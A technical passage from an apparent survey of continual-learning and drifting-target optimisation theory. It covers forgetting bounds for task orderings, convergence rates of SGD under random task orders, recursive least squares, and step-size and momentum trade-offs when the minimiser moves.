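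The projection $P_m$ removes the part of the error that task $m$ can detect and leaves the rest alone. By Pythagoras' theorem,

$$\lVert\theta_t-\theta^*\rVert^2 = \lVert\theta_{t-1}-\theta^*\rVert^2 - \lVert\theta_t-\theta_{t-1}\rVert^2,$$

so the distance to $\theta^*$ never grows, whichever task comes next.

The distance to $\theta^*$ may shrink very slowly, though. Suppose the model has two parameters and there are two tasks with one example each. The solution sets are two lines that cross at $\theta^*$, at an angle of 10 degrees. Once the parameters are on one line, each projection onto the other multiplies their distance from $\theta^*$ by $\cos 10° \approx 0.985$. The learner has to switch tasks about 300 times to reduce the distance to 1% of its starting value. At an angle of 1 degree it would need about 30,000 switches, so no useful bound on the distance holds for all pairs of tasks.

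The loss behaves much better. If the inputs have length one, the squared error on a task is the squared distance to its line. A point on one of the 10-degree lines, at distance 1 from the crossing, is only 0.17 away from the other line and has a loss of 0.03 there. After $k$ trainings that alternate between two lines at angle $\varphi$, the average loss on the two tasks is at most

$$\tfrac12\,(\cos^2\varphi)^{k-1}\sin^2\varphi$$

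times the initial squared distance. When the learner has seen each task once ($k=2$), the worst angle is 45 degrees. At $k=100$ it is about 6 degrees, and even there the bound is only 0.002. Tasks that are nearly parallel take the longest to reconcile, but they also disagree least.

Evron and colleagues define forgetting as the average loss on the tasks seen so far. In their setting, each task has zero loss right after the model trains on it, so this average equals the average rise in loss since then.

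A model with more parameters than there are training examples across all tasks can usually fit all the training data at once, even if the true relation between inputs and outputs differs from task to task. The assumption that the tasks share a minimiser is therefore mild for large models. For the same reason, these results concern the loss on the training data, and bounds for new data need further assumptions.

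### Order effects

In one example, 101 lines pass through $\theta^*$ in a plane, each turned 0.9 degrees from the one before, so the last is perpendicular to the first. The learner starts on the first line at distance 1 from $\theta^*$ and projects its parameters onto each later line in order. Each projection multiplies the distance by $\cos 0.9°$, so it is still 0.988 after all 100 projections. The parameters rotate with the lines and barely approach $\theta^*$. They fit the last task perfectly, but their squared distance from the first line is 0.98, and their average squared distance from all the lines is 0.49. If the same lines are shuffled, one pass typically reduces the distance from $\theta^*$ to less than a billionth.

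Evron and colleagues proved a theorem about this effect. Their sequence also changes gradually, but most of its tasks stay close to the first, so nearly all are almost perpendicular to the last. After $k$ tasks, the average loss on past tasks is within order $1/\sqrt k$ of the largest possible value. A slowly changing stream can cause almost total forgetting even when the target never moves and the learner fits every task as it arrives.

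Repetition prevents this. If $T$ tasks recur in a fixed cycle, Evron and colleagues bound the worst-case average loss after $k$ trainings by $T^2/\sqrt k$, once the learner has completed more than $T$ cycles. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (Levinstein, Attia and colleagues, 2025) lists a later bound of $T^3/k$, which is smaller over the same range. No bound can be better than order $T^2/k$. If each task is instead drawn at random from the collection, the expected average loss is at most $9(d-\bar r)/k$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $\bar r$ is the average number of independent examples in a task. This bound doesn't depend on the number of tasks, but it is weak for large models because of the factor $d$.

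The turning lines suggest that dissimilar tasks should follow one another. Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, tested this with a greedy rule that always picks the unseen task that moves the parameters furthest. The rule beat a random order on 50 synthetic regression tasks and on 50 image-classification tasks, for which they trained a linear classifier on the features of a fixed network. But they constructed collections of $d-1$ tasks on which a single greedy pass ends with an average loss of at least $\frac18-\frac1{4d}$, so adding more tasks does not drive the loss to zero. If the rule may return to earlier tasks, the loss converges at a rate of $k^{-1/3}$.

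Tsipory and colleagues point out that the preference can reverse if we measure the loss on each new task before the learner trains on it. Placing similar tasks next to each other then helps, because each task prepares the learner for the next. An order that is good for retaining old tasks can therefore be bad for predicting new ones, even when the target is fixed.

### A random order makes the tasks an i.i.d. sample

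Random orders are easier to analyse because they bring back the i.i.d. assumption, with whole tasks in place of single examples. Define the loss of task $m$ as half the squared distance to its solution set:

$$f_m(\theta)=\tfrac12\operatorname{dist}(\theta,S_m)^2 .$$

The gradient of $f_m$ at $\theta$ is $\theta$ minus its projection onto $S_m$, so an SGD step of size 1 moves $\theta$ to that projection. Training on a task to convergence is equivalent to one such step, and a random sequence of tasks is an i.i.d. sample for SGD.

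Here $\theta^*$ minimises every $f_m$, so the noise that normally keeps constant-step SGD fluctuating around a minimum vanishes at $\theta^*$. SGD can therefore converge without reducing its step size. Optimisation theorists call this the interpolation regime.

At each step, the squared distance to $\theta^*$ falls by the squared distance between the current parameters and the next task's solution set. These decreases sum to at most $\lVert\theta_0-\theta^*\rVert^2$, so the expected squared distance to a random task's solution set, averaged over $k$ steps, is at most $\lVert\theta_0-\theta^*\rVert^2/k$. But the learner ends up with the last parameters, whose loss can be higher than the average over the run.

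A bound on the last parameters took much longer. In *Better Rates for Random Task Orderings in Continual Linear Models* (2025), Evron and co-authors proved a rate of $k^{-1/4}$ that does not depend on $d$. Attia, Schliserman and colleagues improved it to $k^{-1/2}$ in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2025). Dereziński and Dong then reached slightly better than $k^{-3/4}$ in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* (2026). Two months later, they published a proof of the optimal rate, $1/k$, in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (2026). Two AI models found this proof, with Gemini spotting a connection to operator theory and ChatGPT supplying a complete argument.

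The central idea of the proof is short. The expected squared distance to the next task's solution set equals the expected fall in $\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2$ from step $k$ to step $k+1$. Because the tasks are i.i.d., deleting any one of $k+1$ tasks leaves a sequence with the same distribution as $k$ fresh tasks. The expected fall therefore equals the average effect of deleting one task. Dereziński and Dong prove that, for any fixed sequence, the effects of all $k+1$ deletions add up to at most three times the initial squared distance. The result is a bound of

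$$\frac{3\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta^*\rVert^2}{k+1}.$$

With the initial distance and the size of the data scaled to 1, the new bound guarantees an expected loss below 0.01 after about 300 random tasks. The previous bound of order $k^{-1/2}$, which Tsipory and colleagues quote as $13/\sqrt k$, gives the same guarantee only after 1.7 million. However, the older bound also covers a shuffled single pass in which no task repeats, whereas the new proof requires independent draws.

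Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, then proved the rate $1/k$ with standard tools of convex optimisation. The rate holds for a fresh random task and also for the tasks the learner has already seen, for which the average of $f_m$ is at most $10\lVert\theta_0-\theta^*\rVert^2/k$ in expectation.

Convergence does not require the solution sets to be flat. *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (2023) studies classifiers that must classify every example correctly by a margin. Each example restricts the parameters to one side of a flat boundary, so a task's solution set is a region with flat faces. When the tasks come in random order, the parameters converge with probability one to the region that all tasks share. Schliserman and Koren's bound for such sets is of order $(\log k)^2/k$.

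Levinstein and colleagues show that no method can beat $1/k$ on the average loss over the whole collection, because some tasks may not have appeared yet. A task that makes up a fraction $1/k$ of the collection has about a 37% chance of being missing from $k$ random draws, and it can contribute up to $1/k$ to the average loss.

### Regularisation schedules

Before the 2026 proofs, the only known way to reach $1/k$ was to change the algorithm. Levinstein and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the previous parameters:

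$$\theta_t=\arg\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\lVert X_m\theta-y_m\rVert^2+\tfrac{\lambda_t}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_{t-1}\rVert^2 .$$

Training to convergence without the penalty removes all the error along directions where the task's loss has nonzero curvature. With the penalty, training removes only a fraction $s^2/(s^2+\lambda_t)$ of the error along a direction with curvature $s^2$. Stopping unpenalized training after $N$ gradient steps of size $\gamma$ has a similar effect and removes a fraction $1-(1-\gamma s^2)^N$.

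In both cases the change in the parameters is a linear function of the error, so it is the gradient of a quadratic function. Training on a task is again equivalent to one SGD step, but on a surrogate loss whose shape depends on $\lambda_t$ or $N$. If the learner changes its penalty from task to task, the surrogates change too, and SGD runs on time-varying objectives. Levinstein and colleagues proved that, with a suitably decreasing step size, the last SGD iterate still converges at rate $1/k$ if every surrogate is convex and smooth, stays close enough to the original loss and has $\theta^*$ as a minimiser. Because all the surrogates must share this minimiser, the result covers changes in the learner's own penalty but not a moving target.

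Let $R^2$ be the largest curvature of any task's loss, and suppose the learner will see $k$ tasks. The two schedules are

$$\lambda=R^2(\ln k-1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda_t=\frac{13R^2}{3}\cdot\frac{k+1}{k-t+2}.$$

The expected loss is at most $5\ln k/k$ with the fixed penalty and $20/(k+1)$ with the increasing one, both multiplied by $R^2\lVert\theta_0-\theta^*\rVert^2$. For $k=100$, the increasing penalty rises from $4.3R^2$ to $219R^2$, so a task removes at most 19% of the error in any direction at the start of the sequence and 0.5% at the end. The learner needs $k$ in advance, and its updates become so small by the end that it would have serious difficulty following a target that later moved.

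Levinstein and colleagues left open whether such rates require regularisation. The 2026 proofs showed that regularisation is unnecessary when the tasks share a minimiser and arrive in random order, because training each task to convergence also achieves the optimal $1/k$ rate.

### Tasks that disagree

The case for a penalty is stronger when no shared minimiser exists. If each flip in the earlier coin example is a separate task, the solution sets are two points, 0 and 1, and training to convergence jumps between them for ever. At the best compromise, 0.5, each task's gradient is still nonzero. Schliserman and Koren's general bound therefore has an extra term, proportional to the step size times the variance of these gradients, and that term remains however many tasks the learner sees.

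In this example the penalty $\lambda_t=t-1$ solves the problem. The update becomes

$$\theta_t=\frac{y_t+(t-1)\,\theta_{t-1}}{t},$$

which is the running average of the targets and converges to 0.5. The penalty simply counts the past examples, so each new one gets its fair share of influence.

When a model has many parameters, past data may cover some directions well and others hardly at all, and a penalty with a single coefficient cannot account for the difference. Levinstein and colleagues proved that no schedule for that coefficient can reduce the loss on past tasks faster than $1/k$ in the worst case, even when the tasks share a minimiser. A penalty that uses a full $d\times d$ matrix can keep that loss at zero.

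### Recursive least squares and the result of Zhu and colleagues

Zhu and colleagues base their convergence proof on a matrix of this kind. It starts as $Q_0=I$, and task $t$ changes the matrix and the parameters as follows:

$$Q_t=Q_{t-1}+c\sum_i x_{t,i}x_{t,i}^\top,\qquad \theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-Q_t^{-1}\sum_i g(x_{t,i}^\top\theta_{t-1},\,y_{t,i})\,x_{t,i}.$$

The sums run over the task's examples, and $g$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction $x^\top\theta$. The constant $c$ depends on the curvature of the loss. An additional step keeps the parameters inside a ball known to contain $\theta^*$.

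For linear regression with squared loss, $c=1$ and $g=x^\top\theta-y$. Leaving the ball aside, we can multiply the second equation by $Q_t$ and simplify:

$$Q_t\theta_t=Q_{t-1}\theta_{t-1}+\sum_i y_{t,i}\,x_{t,i}.$$

So $Q_t\theta_t$ accumulates a sum over all examples so far, and $\theta_t$ is exactly the least-squares fit to all past data, with a small penalty for moving away from $\theta_0$. This is classical recursive least squares. It stores no examples, because $Q_t$ and $\theta_t$ together contain everything about them that the fit needs.

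As a result, the order of the tasks no longer matters. On the 101 turning lines, recursive least squares leaves at most about 5% of the initial distance in any order, whereas projection left 99%.

Zhu and colleagues need much weaker assumptions about the data than i.i.d. sampling. The inputs must be bounded, but they may depend on one another and change distribution from task to task. The noise only has to be a martingale difference, as in the earlier results on least squares. The theorem covers logistic regression and models with censored outputs as well as linear regression, provided that one $\theta^*$ is correct for all tasks. After $m$ tasks,

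$$\lVert\theta_m-\theta^*\rVert^2=O\!\left(\frac{\log m}{\lambda_{\min}(m)}\right)$$

with probability one. Here $\lambda_{\min}(m)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $I+\sum x x^\top$, summed over all inputs so far. It measures how much data the learner has in the direction that the inputs cover least.

The parameters therefore converge if $\lambda_{\min}(m)$ grows faster than $\log m$. Control theorists call this an excitation condition, because the inputs have to "excite" every direction. It is far weaker than the traditional version, persistent excitation, which requires $\lambda_{\min}(m)$ to grow in proportion to $m$. Suppose one of the inputs is zero except in tasks 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. Only 100 of the first 10,000 tasks then provide information about its coefficient, but $\lambda_{\min}(m)$ still grows like $\sqrt m$ and the error goes to zero. If the input is non-zero only in tasks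 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, $\lambda_{\min}(m)$ grows no faster than $\log m$, and the theorem no longer guarantees convergence. Lai and Wei established the same condition for ordinary least squares in 1982.

The constants in this rate can be large. For the two lines at 10 degrees, $\lambda_{\min}(m)$ is only about $1+0.0076m$. Without noise, the recursion needs some 13,000 tasks to reduce the error in the worst direction to 1%, compared with about 300 for projection. The recursion is this slow because the starting matrix $Q_0=I$ gives the initial guess too much weight. With $Q_0=0.0001\,I$, it needs only two tasks.

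### Average loss on past and future tasks

Zhu and colleagues also bound two average losses. Let $\mathcal L^*_t$ be the average loss of $\theta^*$ on the first $t$ tasks. This loss is not zero if the data are noisy.

| Their term | Meaning | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Average loss of the current parameters $\theta_t$ on the first $t$ tasks | $\mathcal L^*_t+O(\sqrt{\log t/t})$ |
| Regret | Average loss on each task just before the learner trains on it | $\mathcal L^*_t+O(\log t/t)$ |

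Subtracting $\mathcal L^*_t$ from what they call regret and multiplying by $t$ gives a static regret of order $\log t$ against $\theta^*$. Neither bound requires excitation, because an error in a direction in which the inputs rarely vary hardly affects the loss. In the example of the two nearly parallel lines, the loss was low long before the parameters reached the point where the lines cross.

For linear regression, a simpler argument gives a better bound on forgetting. Since $\theta_t$ minimises the total past loss plus $\frac12\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$, its total past loss exceeds that of $\theta^*$ by at most $\frac12\lVert\theta^*-\theta_0\rVert^2$. The average excess is therefore at most $\lVert\theta^*-\theta_0\rVert^2/(2t)$, which shrinks faster than $\sqrt{\log t/t}$. Good retention in the linear case follows directly from storing $Q_t$. The theorem is more useful for nonlinear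 losses and for parameter error.

### Scatter around a fixed centre is not drift

Zhu and colleagues have a second theorem for tasks without a shared minimiser, which covers linear regression only. Task $t$ has its own best parameters $\theta^*_t=\theta^*+\delta_t$, and the deviations $\delta_t$ must satisfy

$$\mathbb E[\delta_t\mid\text{past}]=0 .$$

For instance, each task might draw its parameters independently from a bell curve around $\theta^*$, or from a fixed list. The recursion then converges to the centre $\theta^*$, which the paper calls an approximate common minimiser. With bounded inputs, the rates are the same as before. If the inputs can grow, later tasks get less weight and the rates are somewhat slower.

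A model that converges to the centre of the tasks may not be good at any of them. In a simulation, Zhu and colleagues generated 100 tasks whose true parameters clustered around $(4,2)$, $(5.5,-1.5)$ and $(3,-1)$. SGD jumped to the parameters of whichever group came last, while their method settled near the average of the three groups, which is between 1.4 and 2.2 units from each group's centre. The theorem allows for this because it compares the learner with $\mathcal L^*_t$, the loss of the compromise solution, which includes the loss caused by disagreement between tasks.

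The condition on $\delta_t$ also excludes real drift. If the target moves steadily in one direction, its expected position given the past is not $\theta^*$. A random walk has no trend, but its expected next position is its current position rather than $\theta^*$. Even a target that always returns to $\theta^*$ violates the condition if it tends to stay on one side for several tasks, because its next deviation is then partly predictable.

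The algorithm would fail on such streams too, because it gives all past examples equal weight. In the earlier example of a steadily rising mean, recursive least squares would compute nearly the same lagging average. As $Q_t$ grows, each new task moves the parameters less, so the method has the same weakness as SGD with a shrinking step size.

In *Statistical Theory of Multi-stage Newton Iteration Algorithm for Online Continual Learning*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) extend the idea of a fixed centre beyond linear models. They allow any sufficiently smooth convex loss whose expected curvature has positive lower and upper bounds, and define the centre as the minimiser of the loss averaged over all possible tasks. Their method uses second derivatives of the loss, and they prove that its error is approximately normal for large samples, which makes it possible to compute confidence intervals.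 But the task parameters still vary randomly around one fixed value.

Matrices of this kind also need a lot of memory. For a model with a million parameters, $Q_t$ has $10^{12}$ entries and needs about four terabytes in single precision. The method is practical for a linear layer on top of a fixed, pretrained network, where 2,000 features need only 16 megabytes. Zhu and colleagues mention recent continual-learning systems with this design. Their theorems do not apply to SGD, which keeps no such matrix.

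## Tracking a minimiser that moves

A learner can stay close to a minimiser that keeps moving, but it cannot converge to it. How close it stays depends on the minimiser's speed, the gradient noise and the step size. The standard measure is the tracking error $E_t=\mathbb E\,\lVert\theta_t-\theta^*_t\rVert^2$, the expected squared distance between the parameters $\theta_t$ and the current minimiser $\theta^*_t$.

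### The recursion with a moving target

Suppose that every $F_t$ satisfies the same curvature bounds $\mu$ and $L$, that the gradient is unbiased given the past, and that the minimiser moves by at most $\Delta$ per step. An SGD step at time $t$ still pulls the parameters towards $\theta^*_t$, so the one-step inequality for a fixed minimiser survives in the form

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert\theta_{t+1}-\theta^*_t\rVert^2\le(1-\gamma\mu)E_t+\gamma^2\sigma^2 .$$

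The next step starts from the distance to $\theta^*_{t+1}$, which can be larger by $\Delta$. To square the sum of the two distances, we can use $(a+b)^2\le(1+c)a^2+(1+\frac1c)b^2$, which holds for any $c>0$. Choosing $c=\gamma\mu/2$ gives up half of the contraction to pay for the movement:

$$E_{t+1}\le\Big(1-\frac{\gamma\mu}{2}\Big)E_t+\frac{3\Delta^2}{\gamma\mu}+\frac32\gamma^2\sigma^2 .$$

Summing the geometric series leaves three terms:

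$$E_t\le\Big(1-\frac{\gamma\mu}{2}\Big)^tE_0+\frac{6\Delta^2}{\gamma^2\mu^2}+\frac{3\gamma\sigma^2}{\mu}.$$

The start-up error decays exponentially. The drift term is the square of the lag between the iterate and the minimiser. Each step removes a fraction of about $\gamma\mu$ of this lag while the target's movement adds $\Delta$, and the two balance when the lag is $\Delta/(\gamma\mu)$. The noise term comes from the fluctuation of constant-step SGD around the minimiser. A larger step reduces the lag but increases the noise, so no constant step size removes both.

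The lag is worst in flat directions. Suppose the minimiser of a quadratic loss moves by 0.01 per step and the step size is 0.07. Along a direction with curvature 1, the learner trails by 0.14, which adds 0.01 to the loss. Along one with curvature 0.01, it trails by 14, which adds about 1. When the target is fixed, errors in flat directions hardly matter because the loss there is nearly level, but when it moves, the lag can grow so large that it adds more to the loss in a flat direction than in a steep one.

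The result also depends on which distribution defines the target. The two-state chain from before switches between $+1$ and $-1$ with probability 0.01. With the loss $\frac12(\theta-z)^2$, the target is fixed at 0 under the long-run distribution, but under the distribution of the next reading given the last one, it is 0.98 or $-0.98$ and jumps whenever the chain switches. A learner with step size 1 repeats the last reading, so its squared error is 1 by the first definition and 0.0004 by the second. Recent tracking theorems use the second definition, under which dependence between examples makes the target move.

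### The best constant step size

Leaving aside the constants, the error that remains after start-up is $\gamma\sigma^2/\mu+\Delta^2/(\gamma^2\mu^2)$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\gamma$ to zero gives

$$\gamma^\star=\Big(\frac{2\Delta^2}{\mu\sigma^2}\Big)^{1/3},\qquad \text{error floor}\approx1.9\,\Big(\frac{\Delta\sigma^2}{\mu^2}\Big)^{2/3}.$$

If the target moves eight times more slowly, the optimal step size and the floor both fall by a factor of four. The formula applies only if $\gamma^\star$ is below the smoothness limit, which is of order $1/L$.

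For a one-dimensional quadratic we can compute the error exactly. Let the curvature and the noise variance be 1, and let the target move by 0.01 per step in a fixed direction. With step size $\gamma$, the lag settles at $0.01/\gamma$, and the variance settles at $\gamma/(2-\gamma)$, the same value as for a fixed target.

| Step size | Squared lag | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.005 | 1.005 |
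| 0.03 | 0.111 | 0.015 | 0.126 |
| 0.07 | 0.020 | 0.036 | 0.057 |
| 0.2 | 0.003 | 0.111 | 0.114 |
| 1 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The best step size is about 0.07. The learner then trails the target by 0.14, the distance the target moves in 14 steps. A step size of $1/t$, which is ideal for a fixed target, averages all past data. After 10,000 steps the target has moved to 100 and the average is near 50, so the squared error is about 2,500 and still growing.

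*On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization* (Sahu, Hogan and Wells, 2026) derives an error floor of $3(\Delta\sigma^2/\mu^2)^{2/3}$, which its theorem guarantees only up to a further constant. In this example, the formula gives 0.139 at a step size of 0.093. The true minimum is 0.057, so the formula overstates the error by a factor of about 2.5. The result is much more useful for choosing the step size, because the actual error at a step size of 0.093 is 0.060.

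Their high-probability bound also replaces $\Delta$ with a weighted sum of the squared movements so far, with exponentially less weight on older ones. This matters when a target stays still for long periods and then jumps. With a step size of 0.07, the learner removes nine tenths of the error from a jump within 32 steps, but a bound that uses the largest movement for every step is as large as if the target jumped at every step.

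Defining the target differently can make the error vanish. In *Time-Varying Optimization for Streaming Data Via Temporal Weighting*, Ul Abrar, Michelusi and Larsson (2025) define the target as the minimiser of a weighted average of all past losses and assume that the learner can store all past examples. With equal weights, they prove that the distance between gradient descent and this target shrinks as $1/t$, because one more example hardly changes a long average and so the target slows down. In the example above, the learner would track this target almost perfectly and still be 50 units from the current minimiser. If the weights decay geometrically with age, the target keeps moving and the bound on the distance no longer goes to zero.

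### Where the trade-off comes from, and when it is optimal

Engineers studied this problem long before continual learning. *A Dynamic Stochastic Approximation Method* (Dupac, 1965) analysed stochastic approximation for a production process whose optimum moves while the operators search for it, and proposed a modified procedure for an optimum that moves roughly linearly in time. *Stationary and Nonstationary Learning Characteristics of the LMS Adaptive Filter* (Widrow, McCool and colleagues, 1976) gave the analysis that became standard in signal processing. The least-mean-squares (LMS) filter is SGD on the squared loss of a linear model, and was used early on to cancel echoes and adjust antennas. Widrow and colleagues found that the error from noise is proportional to the speed of adaptation, the error from lag is inversely proportional to it, and the best speed makes the two errors equal.

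In their analysis the lag error falls as $1/\gamma$, whereas the bound above has $1/\gamma^2$. The difference comes from how the target moves. Theirs follows a random process, so successive movements partly cancel. For a random walk with steps of length $\Delta$ on the one-dimensional quadratic, the exact error is

$$\frac{\gamma^2\sigma^2+\Delta^2}{\gamma(2-\gamma)}\approx\frac{\gamma\sigma^2}{2}+\frac{\Delta^2}{2\gamma}.$$

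With $\Delta=0.01$ and $\sigma^2=1$, the best step size is about 0.01 and the error is about 0.010. If the target instead moves the same distance per step in a constant direction, the best step size is seven times larger and the error is nearly six times larger. Choosing a good step size therefore requires knowing more than how far the target moves per step.

Could a cleverer method beat the $2/3$ power for targets in general? Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, shows that in the worst case it cannot, apart from constants. A fixed point of a map is a point that the map leaves in place, and here each map $x\mapsto M_tx+b_t$ shrinks distances by a factor of at most $1-c$. SGD on a quadratic loss with curvature between $c$ and 1 is a special case. Let $W=\sum_t\lVert\theta^*_{t+1}-\theta^*_t\rVert^2$ be the sum of the squared movements. Over $T$ steps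 with a constant step size, the summed tracking error is at most

$$\frac{\lVert\theta_1-\theta^*_1\rVert^2}{\gamma c}+\frac{\gamma\tau\sigma^2T}{c\,(2-\gamma c)}+\frac{W}{\gamma^2c^2},$$

where $\tau$ is 1 for independent noise and larger for correlated noise. Dividing by $T$ for the steadily moving target gives exactly the totals in the table above, apart from the start-up term, so the bound is not loose there.

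With the best step size and a correct starting point, the summed error is below $2(\tau\sigma^2T)^{2/3}W^{1/3}/c^{4/3}$. If the target moves by $\Delta$ every step, then $W$ is about $T\Delta^2$ and the average error is again of order $(\Delta\sigma^2/c^2)^{2/3}$ for independent noise. Khodadadian proves a lower bound of the same order in one dimension with Gaussian noise. It holds for every estimator, even one that sees the entire stream before answering. For $\sigma=c=1$, it applies to long streams with movements up to about 0.18 per step. The constants in the two bounds differ by a factor of about 8,000, so the bounds establish the exponents but give little information about the achievable error in a particular case. The lower bound is also for the hardest targets with a given $W$, and a learner that knew the direction of a steady drift could remove the lag.

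Correlated noise makes tracking harder. When the noise is correlated like the two-state chain, $\tau$ is 99, the same factor that inflated the variance of an average. The floor then rises by a factor of $99^{2/3}$, or about 21. The lower bound shows that this increase is unavoidable if the target moves slowly compared with how fast the correlations fade.

Choosing the best step size requires knowing both the drift and the noise. One remedy is to run several trackers with different step sizes and weight their answers by past accuracy. Khodadadian proves that the combined error is at most that of the best tracker plus a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of trackers. However, the method needs an extra unbiased observation of the target to score the trackers. The paper applies the method to estimating a policy's long-run reward in a changing environment, where a simulator provides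 these observations. A learner on an ordinary data stream may not have them.

### Changing the step size over time

A constant step size that is right for tracking is slow at the start. Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2023), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, distinguish two regimes. If $\Delta/\sigma\ge\sqrt{\mu/(16L^3)}$, drift dominates and the best step size is the largest stable one, of order $1/L$. Below that threshold the best step size is smaller, and it pays to begin with a large step and reduce it in stages. Each stage moves the step size halfway towards $\gamma^\star$, where it stays. With $\mathcal E$ for the error floor and $E_0$ for the initial squared distance, the times to reach the floor are of order

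$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2\mathcal E}\log\frac{E_0}{\mathcal E}\ \text{ (constant step)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac L\mu\log\frac{E_0}{\mathcal E}+\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2\mathcal E}\ \text{ (step decay)}.$$

The logarithm no longer multiplies the noise term. In the one-dimensional example, $\Delta/\sigma$ is 0.01, below the threshold of 0.25, so drift is small relative to noise. A learner that starts 100 units behind the target needs more than 100 steps at the constant step size of 0.07 to get within a quarter of the minimum error. It gets equally close with ten steps at 0.5 followed by about 20 at 0.07. The larger steps help only at the start, since both schedules end with the same step size and the same error floor.

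If the target jumps later, the learner is in effect at the start again. We can see how the step size should respond by choosing it to minimise the error after one update. For curvature 1, the squared error after the update is $(1-\gamma)^2E+\gamma^2\sigma^2$, which is smallest at

$$\gamma=\frac{E}{E+\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose $\sigma^2=1$ and a jump raises the squared error from 0.04 to 1. The best step size rises from 0.04 to 1/2. If the target then stays still, the next step sizes are 1/3, 1/4 and so on, so the jump restarts the $1/t$ schedule. Continual small movements of the target stop the error, and hence the step size, from going to zero.

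In *Learning Rate Schedules in the Presence of Distribution Shift*, Fahrbach, Javanmard and colleagues (2023) derive step-size schedules to minimise dynamic regret, the total excess loss over the best answer at each step. For linear regression, they approximate SGD by a continuous-time random process and solve for the optimal schedule. For convex losses, they choose the step sizes that minimise an upper bound on regret, and for strongly convex losses they also prove a lower bound that matches the upper bound up to constants. The data distribution may depend on the learner's past actions. For non-convex losses, they bound the size of the gradients instead of the excess loss. In all three settings, the best step size typically increases when the distribution shifts.

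An example in the same paper shows that a smooth path is not a reliable sign of good tracking. The best weights of a two-parameter regression follow a spiral, jumping to a new point every 100 steps, and the researchers compare constant step sizes of 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest step size produces by far the most erratic path but also the lowest regret, because it reaches each new point soonest.

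### Momentum

Most practitioners don't use plain SGD. They add momentum, so that each update also repeats part of the previous one. In Polyak's heavy-ball version,

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\gamma\nabla\ell(\theta_t,z_t)+\beta(\theta_t-\theta_{t-1}),$$

where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1 and is often 0.9. Nesterov's version differs in that it evaluates the gradient at a point slightly ahead, $\theta_t+\beta(\theta_t-\theta_{t-1})$. Since every gradient keeps contributing to later updates in proportions $1,\beta,\beta^2,\dots$, its total effect is $\gamma/(1-\beta)$. With $\beta=0.9$, the effective step size is ten times the nominal one.

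For a fixed minimiser and small constant steps, momentum does little more than rescale the step size. Yuan, Ying and Sayed (2016), in *On the Influence of Momentum Acceleration on Online Learning*, proved that momentum with step size $\gamma$ and SGD with step size $\gamma/(1-\beta)$ stay close to each other at every step. The expected squared difference between them is of order $\gamma^{3/2}$ in general and $\gamma^2$ for a quadratic loss, provided $\beta$ is not too close to 1. Momentum accelerates convergence when gradients are exact, but gradient noise largely hides the speed-up in this regime.

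Sahu and colleagues ask what happens when the minimiser moves, and conclude that momentum is provably worse if drift dominates. Their bound for momentum has the same three terms as the one for SGD. The start-up error has an additional factor of $1/(1-\beta)^2$. The other two terms, without their constants, compare as follows:

| Method | Noise term | Drift term |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, step size $\gamma$ | $\gamma\sigma^2/\mu$ | $\Delta^2/(\gamma^2\mu^2)$ |
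| SGD, step size $\gamma/(1-\beta)$ | $\gamma\sigma^2/(\mu(1-\beta))$ | $(1-\beta)^2\Delta^2/(\gamma^2\mu^2)$ |
| Momentum, step size $\gamma$ | $\gamma\sigma^2/(\mu(1-\beta))$ | $(2+\beta)^2\Delta^2/(\gamma^2\mu^2)$ |

The noise penalty of $1/(1-\beta)$ is exactly what the larger effective step would cause in SGD. The larger step would also reduce the lag in SGD, but the bound does not include this benefit. At $\beta=0.9$, the bound's drift term is 841 times that of SGD with the same effective step.

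A quadratic loss with a steadily moving target shows whether this gap is real. Let the target move at velocity $v$ and let the curvature be $a$. Once the learner has settled, its average movement per step is also $v$, so the heavy-ball update becomes

$$v=\gamma a\cdot\text{lag}+\beta v,\qquad\text{hence}\qquad\text{lag}=\frac{v(1-\beta)}{\gamma a}.$$

This is exactly the lag of SGD with step size $\gamma/(1-\beta)$, so it does not depend on $\beta$ if we hold that effective step fixed. In the running example, momentum with $\gamma=0.007$ and $\beta=0.9$ lags by 0.14, the same as SGD with step size 0.07. Its variance is 0.035 instead of 0.036, so its total error is slightly lower. For this kind of drift, the missing factor of $(1-\beta)^2$ is a weakness of the upper bound, not of the algorithm.

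### Where the momentum penalty comes from

Some of the reported penalty comes from comparing the methods at the same nominal step size. In their main experiment, Sahu and colleagues track the minimiser of a strongly convex quadratic with 100 parameters. The minimiser moves by 0.01 per step, and they report the mean squared error after 5,000 steps, averaged over 20 runs. These are the results for $\beta=0.9$:

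| Method | Nominal step | Effective step | $\sigma^2=0.1$ | $\sigma^2=0.5$ | $\sigma^2=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.03 | 1.23 | 1.47 |
| Heavy ball | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 2.36 | 3.90 |
| SGD | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 2.54 | 4.29 |
| Heavy ball | 0.10 | 1 | 5.17 | 27.41 | 40.67 |

At a nominal step of 0.10, heavy ball is about ten times worse than SGD. But heavy ball at 0.01 has the same effective step as SGD at 0.10, and it is then slightly better at every noise level. With $\beta=0.99$ and a nominal step of 0.10, the error reaches 401 at the highest noise level, but the effective step is then 10, at which SGD would diverge on this loss. The experiment shows that adding momentum without reducing the step size is harmful, which the fixed-target theory already predicts.

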